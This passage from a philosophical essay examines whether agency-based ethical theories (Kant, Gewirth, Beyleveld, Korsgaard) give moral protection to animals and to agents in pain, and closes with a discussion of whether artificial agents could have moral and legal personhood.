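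The claim about insensitivity is a prediction about human psychology, and it may often be correct. But a farmhand could be rough with pigs all his life and gentle with people. Our agent feels nothing for anyone and has no kindness to lose, so this argument gives it no reason to spare the piglet. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, thinks the argument is incoherent. Nobody worries that breaking stones will make a quarryman heartless, so the argument depends on animals being enough like us for us to be cruel to them. But if they are, then whatever is wrong with cruelty to people is wrong with cruelty to animals too.

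Kant's better reason for denying duties to animals is that autonomous beings make moral laws for themselves and each other, and animals take no part in this. Korsgaard replies that those who make the laws can still protect those who don't. In his review of her book, Sebo (2019) says that rational agents might be the source of the duties without being the only ones to whom we owe them. A parliament with no child members, for example, can give children a right to go to school. O'Neill relied on a similar distinction when she based environmental ethics on the obligations of agents, since only agents can have obligations but other beings can benefit from them. An account based on agency could therefore protect the piglet, but to show that it must, we need an argument that agents can't reasonably leave animals out of their laws.

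### Rights in proportion to agency

Gewirth tries to extend the rights of agents to beings that fall short of agency. According to his principle of proportionality, if a quality that justifies a right comes in degrees, whoever has less of the quality has less of the right. Agency justifies the rights to freedom and well-being, so children, animals and people with severe mental disabilities have these rights to the degree that they approach agency. A toddler has no right to cross the road when she likes, because she can't yet judge the traffic, but she gains freedom as she learns.

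This seems to imply that an exceptionally good planner has stronger rights than an average one. Gewirth avoids this result by setting a threshold. Anyone who can control their behaviour and act for purposes they have reasons to pursue is fully an agent, and further ability doesn't strengthen their rights, just as everyone who passes a driving test gets the same licence. But someone who narrowly fails gets no licence, so it is unclear why a being that falls just short of agency should get most of a right.

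Beyleveld, who once accepted Gewirth's rule, now thinks it is mistaken and the reasoning behind it invalid. Gewirthians have reason to be dissatisfied with the rule, because the argument for the PGC gives rights to beings that have to claim them to understand themselves as agents. A piglet doesn't have to claim anything, and having some of an agent's abilities doesn't commit it to a partial claim.

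Gewirth's rule also gives some strange rankings. An adult pig can learn and solve problems much better than a newborn baby, so under the rule it should have stronger rights. Gewirth can answer that the baby is a potential agent, but that is different from being close to agency now, and it doesn't help a baby who will die of an illness before becoming an agent. If two animals would suffer equally from an operation but one is much better at finding hidden food, the rule gives the better forager more protection, although its skill has nothing to do with how much the operation hurts.

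### Precaution

Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson replaced Gewirth's rule with an argument from uncertainty. Agnes can't be certain that anyone else is an agent, since she can only observe how they behave. Suppose Brian behaves like an agent. Mistakenly treating him as an agent wouldn't violate the PGC, but mistakenly treating him as a mere thing would. Because the PGC binds her categorically, she must not risk violating it.

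The piglet doesn't behave like an agent, and Agnes can't treat it as one. Agents can waive their rights, but nothing the piglet does would count as doing so. Still, she can't be certain that it isn't an agent, so Beyleveld concludes that she has some duties to it, as far as she can identify interests that she would have to protect in an apparent agent. She can tell, for instance, that it has an interest in staying alive. Beyleveld and Pattinson hold that when she can't protect everyone, she should, other things being equal, give priority to the being that is more likely to be an agent. This view improves on Gewirth's rule because the differences of degree are in the evidence for agency, so nobody has to possess a fraction of a right.

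However, protecting something that isn't an agent can harm real agents. If a doctor gives the last dose of an antibiotic to a being that only seems to be an agent, a real agent may die. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) say in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that we can simply err on the side of caution when one kind of mistake is clearly worse than the other. They find this plausible for animals, but not for artificial intelligence (AI), where they think either mistake could do grave harm.

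A more basic problem is that the precautionary argument protects the piglet for the wrong reason. On this view, the farmhand must not castrate the piglet without pain relief because the piglet might, against all appearances, be able to reflect on its purposes. If scientists proved that no piglet can do this, the duty would disappear, but the piglet would suffer just as much. Most people who object to the operation are already fairly sure that piglets don't reflect on their purposes.

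### Korsgaard on what is good for a creature

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard tries to show that agents must protect animals for the animals' own sake. She starts from the claim that everything good is good for someone. Sharpening is good for a knife only because it helps the knife work. An animal can also function well, but unlike a knife it experiences its own condition and pursues what is good for it, so things can go well or badly from its own point of view.

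Korsgaard then considers someone who decides to grow vegetables. He treats having a garden as good absolutely, by which she means good from everyone's point of view. He expects his neighbours, even if they don't like gardening, not to trample his beans without an important reason, and perhaps to help if he needs it. His only basis for expecting this is that the garden is good for him. He is therefore treating his own good as something that matters to everyone, simply because he is a creature for whom things can be good or bad. The piglet is such a creature too, so he must regard its good in the same way.

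Kant says that a rational being is an end in itself, and Korsgaard thinks this combines two ideas. An end in itself in the active sense makes laws for itself and others through its choices, while one in the passive sense has a good that is worth pursuing. The piglet is an end only in the passive sense, so we have duties to it but it has none to us. Chignell points out that Korsgaard can't rely on Kant's own tests to support this. The universal law test has the same problem with most of what people do to animals as it had with the secret damage, and the formula of humanity, as Kant understood it, doesn't cover animals at all.

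Korsgaard treats babies differently from animals. She says that a baby is a person at an early stage of life, not a special kind of being. Moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life, so a woman doesn't lose hers when she develops dementia. This is a natural way to think about a baby who will grow up, but for a baby who will soon die, Korsgaard has to appeal to what human beings are supposed to become. She doesn't need that appeal to protect the baby from pain, though, because the baby, like the piglet, already has a good of its own.

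Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, objects that everyone can see why a garden is worth having for someone in the gardener's situation, but it doesn't follow that the gardener's having one is part of a shared good that everyone has reason to promote. The same problem arose with Iris and Omar, and if Korsgaard can't solve it for two people, she can't solve it for a person and a piglet.

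Chignell focuses on the step from people to animals. The gardener might treat his good as important because it is his own, but then the piglet would have to treat its own good as important too, and it can't. Or he might think his good matters because he is the kind of being that can give things value by choosing them. This second reason fits well with Korsgaard's own view that what is good for someone becomes good absolutely only if a rational being treats it as good. If the ability to give things value is so important, it seems natural to base moral standing on it, as Kant did.

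Korsgaard has a good answer to this in a 2011 essay that Godfrey-Smith quotes. She says that when we value ourselves, we value our "animal self", the self for whom things can be naturally good or bad. If the gardener has a toothache, he wants it to stop for the same reason he would have at the age of two, before he could make laws. So if he thinks his pain gives other people a reason to help him, he can't easily ignore the piglet's. But this answer works only for someone who thinks his pain gives others a reason, and our agent can deny that it does.

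Even if the argument succeeds, it no longer bases protection on agency. The gardener's agency explains why he is committed to valuing what is good for creatures, but the piglet is protected because things can be good or bad for it. Korsgaard therefore agrees with utilitarians that all beings that can feel have moral standing. Unlike them, she denies that we can add up what is good for different creatures. So she can't justify painful experiments on a hundred mice by pointing to the larger number of people the experiments would help, and she thinks we should not experiment on animals or eat them.

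### Pain that leaves agency intact

Nadia's case is difficult in a different way, because nobody doubts that she is an agent. Gewirth's list of what agents need includes mental equilibrium, and Beyleveld notes that pain can disturb or destroy it, as can grief, rage and despair. Including mental equilibrium therefore protects agents from most torture. A Gewirthian might add that Nadia can't be unaffected, since she has to make an effort to ignore the pain and probably dreads the evenings.

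That may be true of most severe pain, but it makes the wrong depend on how much the pain distracts her. Suppose a different drug made her pleasantly drowsy for the same hour. She would probably get less done than she does with burning feet, but hardly anyone would think this drug was worse.

Kant and O'Neill can say that Nadia never had a chance to refuse the drug. But she also couldn't have refused a drug secretly given to her that made her smell oranges for an hour. It would be wrong to give her either drug secretly, and the difference between them has nothing to do with consent. Michael Smith can explain the difference better, because Nadia wants very much not to be in pain and doesn't much mind the smell of oranges, so the painful drug interferes more with what she wants. But this seems to get the explanation backwards. Nadia wants the pain to stop because it is bad, and it would be strange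 to say that it is bad only because she wants it to stop.

Korsgaard's later theory allows another answer. She thinks that a creature's good is to function well, and that this includes feeling pleasure on the right occasions, since pleasure guides a healthy animal towards what is good for it. If pain similarly warns us of what is bad for us, then Nadia's pain is a malfunction, because nothing is wrong with her feet. On this account, the pain is bad for her even though her plans succeed. But a thing can malfunction without feeling anything, and Nadia would complain about how the pain feels.

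### What sympathy and interests cover

A sentimentalist can condemn both acts without any of these arguments. Hume thinks we can sympathise with animals, and Schopenhauer was disgusted by Kant's view, which he took to mean that we should pity animals only as practice for pitying people. Anyone who imagines the piglet's pain or Nadia's will want it to stop, whether or not the victim can reflect.

But people don't sympathise with every mind that can suffer. On Hume's account, we catch the feelings of others more easily when they resemble us. A piglet squeals and struggles, but a fish in pain makes no sound we can hear, and a mind without a face or a voice might arouse no feeling at all. In the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He says that humanity would require us to treat them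 gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights. Our agent's victim could be such a creature, and Gewirth would give it the same rights as anyone else.

Hume's general point of view could correct some of these failures, if people thought to take up the position of a fish. According to *Fellow Creatures*, another review of Korsgaard's book, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she gives empathy a more limited role. It lets us grasp that other creatures are important to themselves, as we are to ourselves, and we then use reason to work out what follows. Empathy is a way of discovering which creatures have a good, so our failure to empathise with a creature doesn't make its good less important. But we may still overlook creatures whose lives we can't imagine.

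Accounts based on interests avoid this dependence on feeling for others. If rights protect interests, as Raz holds, then Nadia has a right against the pain whether or not it affects her agency. The piglet has one too if its well-being has ultimate value, which is a further question. The American philosopher Tom Regan answered that animals like the piglet have inherent value because they are subjects of a conscious life, as we are. Chignell points out that Regan treats this value as basic and does not explain what it consists in.

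An interest theorist also has to say which beings have interests. If only beings that can feel pleasure or pain have them, then a mind that has purposes but no such feelings has no interests, and our agent could destroy those purposes without wronging it. Long and colleagues cite David Chalmers's example of a "Vulcan" that is conscious but never feels anything good or bad. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill one. They also describe a broader account of interests, on which your life goes better when your desires are satisfied, whether or not you experience their satisfaction. Some philosophers use this account to explain how we can harm the dead. An account based on agency protects the Vulcan more directly, as long as the Vulcan can reflect on its purposes, because this protection doesn't depend on what the Vulcan feels.

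### Who counts as a good agent?

If standards for agents come from the nature of agency, someone has to determine what that nature is. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, argues that prejudice can distort that judgement. Her target is the view that what makes human agents excellent or defective depends on what human agency is like. Many cultures share negative assumptions about disability, and many disabilities are invisible to other people. She thinks both facts affect our judgements about which ways of acting are defective, and hide the possibility that some disabled people are excellent agents in a different way. Her main example is attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

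Korsgaard's description of Jeremy, who sits down to study and ends up in a bar with a headache, shows how this could happen. Most readers can easily accept him as an example of bad agency because they already think a good agent finishes one thing before starting another. But someone whose attention moves quickly might pursue several projects at once and do well at all of them. Korsgaard could reply that Jeremy fails by his own standards, since he wanted to study. That is true, but it doesn't show whether everyone whose evenings look like his has failed.

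Paakkunainen's challenge concerns how we know what good agency is, so it doesn't show that agency has no standards. She allows that we may be able to avoid the distortions, but only by examining our assumptions and looking closely at how particular disabled people act. She also asks whether there might be several forms of agency, each with its own standards. Though her argument isn't aimed at Gewirth, it raises a worry about his principle of proportionality. If rights depended on how closely someone approached full agency, prejudice about who falls short would also lead us to misjudge who has which rights.

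### Artificial agents

Gewirth's argument doesn't require an agent to be human or biological. Joshua Jowitt argued in 2020 that a legal system that makes legal personhood a condition of having enforceable rights must grant personhood to any artificial agent. He holds that a law must claim to give people an overriding reason to obey it, and that no law can do so if it conflicts with the PGC. Since we can't observe agency directly, he applies the precautionary argument to machines that behave like agents. He answers the objection that new legal persons might reduce the rights of existing ones by saying that slave owners could have made the same objection to emancipation. This reply is fair if the machine is an agent, but if it only behaves like one, people may give up something important without benefiting anyone, a risk that Long and colleagues emphasise.

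Long and colleagues consider it a realistic possibility that agency is enough for moral standing, even without consciousness, but they take no position on whether it is. They distinguish three levels of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own attitudes, and a rational agent can ask whether those attitudes are justified and adopt principles. Each level might matter morally for a different reason. Desires may be enough to give a being interests, while Kantians have traditionally based respect on rationality. The second and third levels are closest to agency as Korsgaard understands it. A being at only the first level might have interests but be unable to question its purposes. It would then be in much the same position as the piglet, except that it might feel nothing.

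In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a similar conclusion from John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls counts someone as a full member of society if they have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, which lets them understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and the other is the ability to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person and make valid claims on others. They add that treating such a being as merely sentient would seriously wrong it, as it would a human being. Their standard is more demanding than Gewirth's, because an agent can have purposes without any sense of justice, and our own agent, which damages minds for profit, might not meet it.

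They don't conclude that artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as human beings, since the two might differ in what keeps them in existence and in why they cooperate. The PGC can allow for such differences because, as Beyleveld points out, it protects things only to the extent that an agent needs them to act. Human beings need air, but an agent with a different constitution might not, and would have a right to whatever it needed instead. To know whether someone had damaged such an agent, we would first have to find out what it needed.
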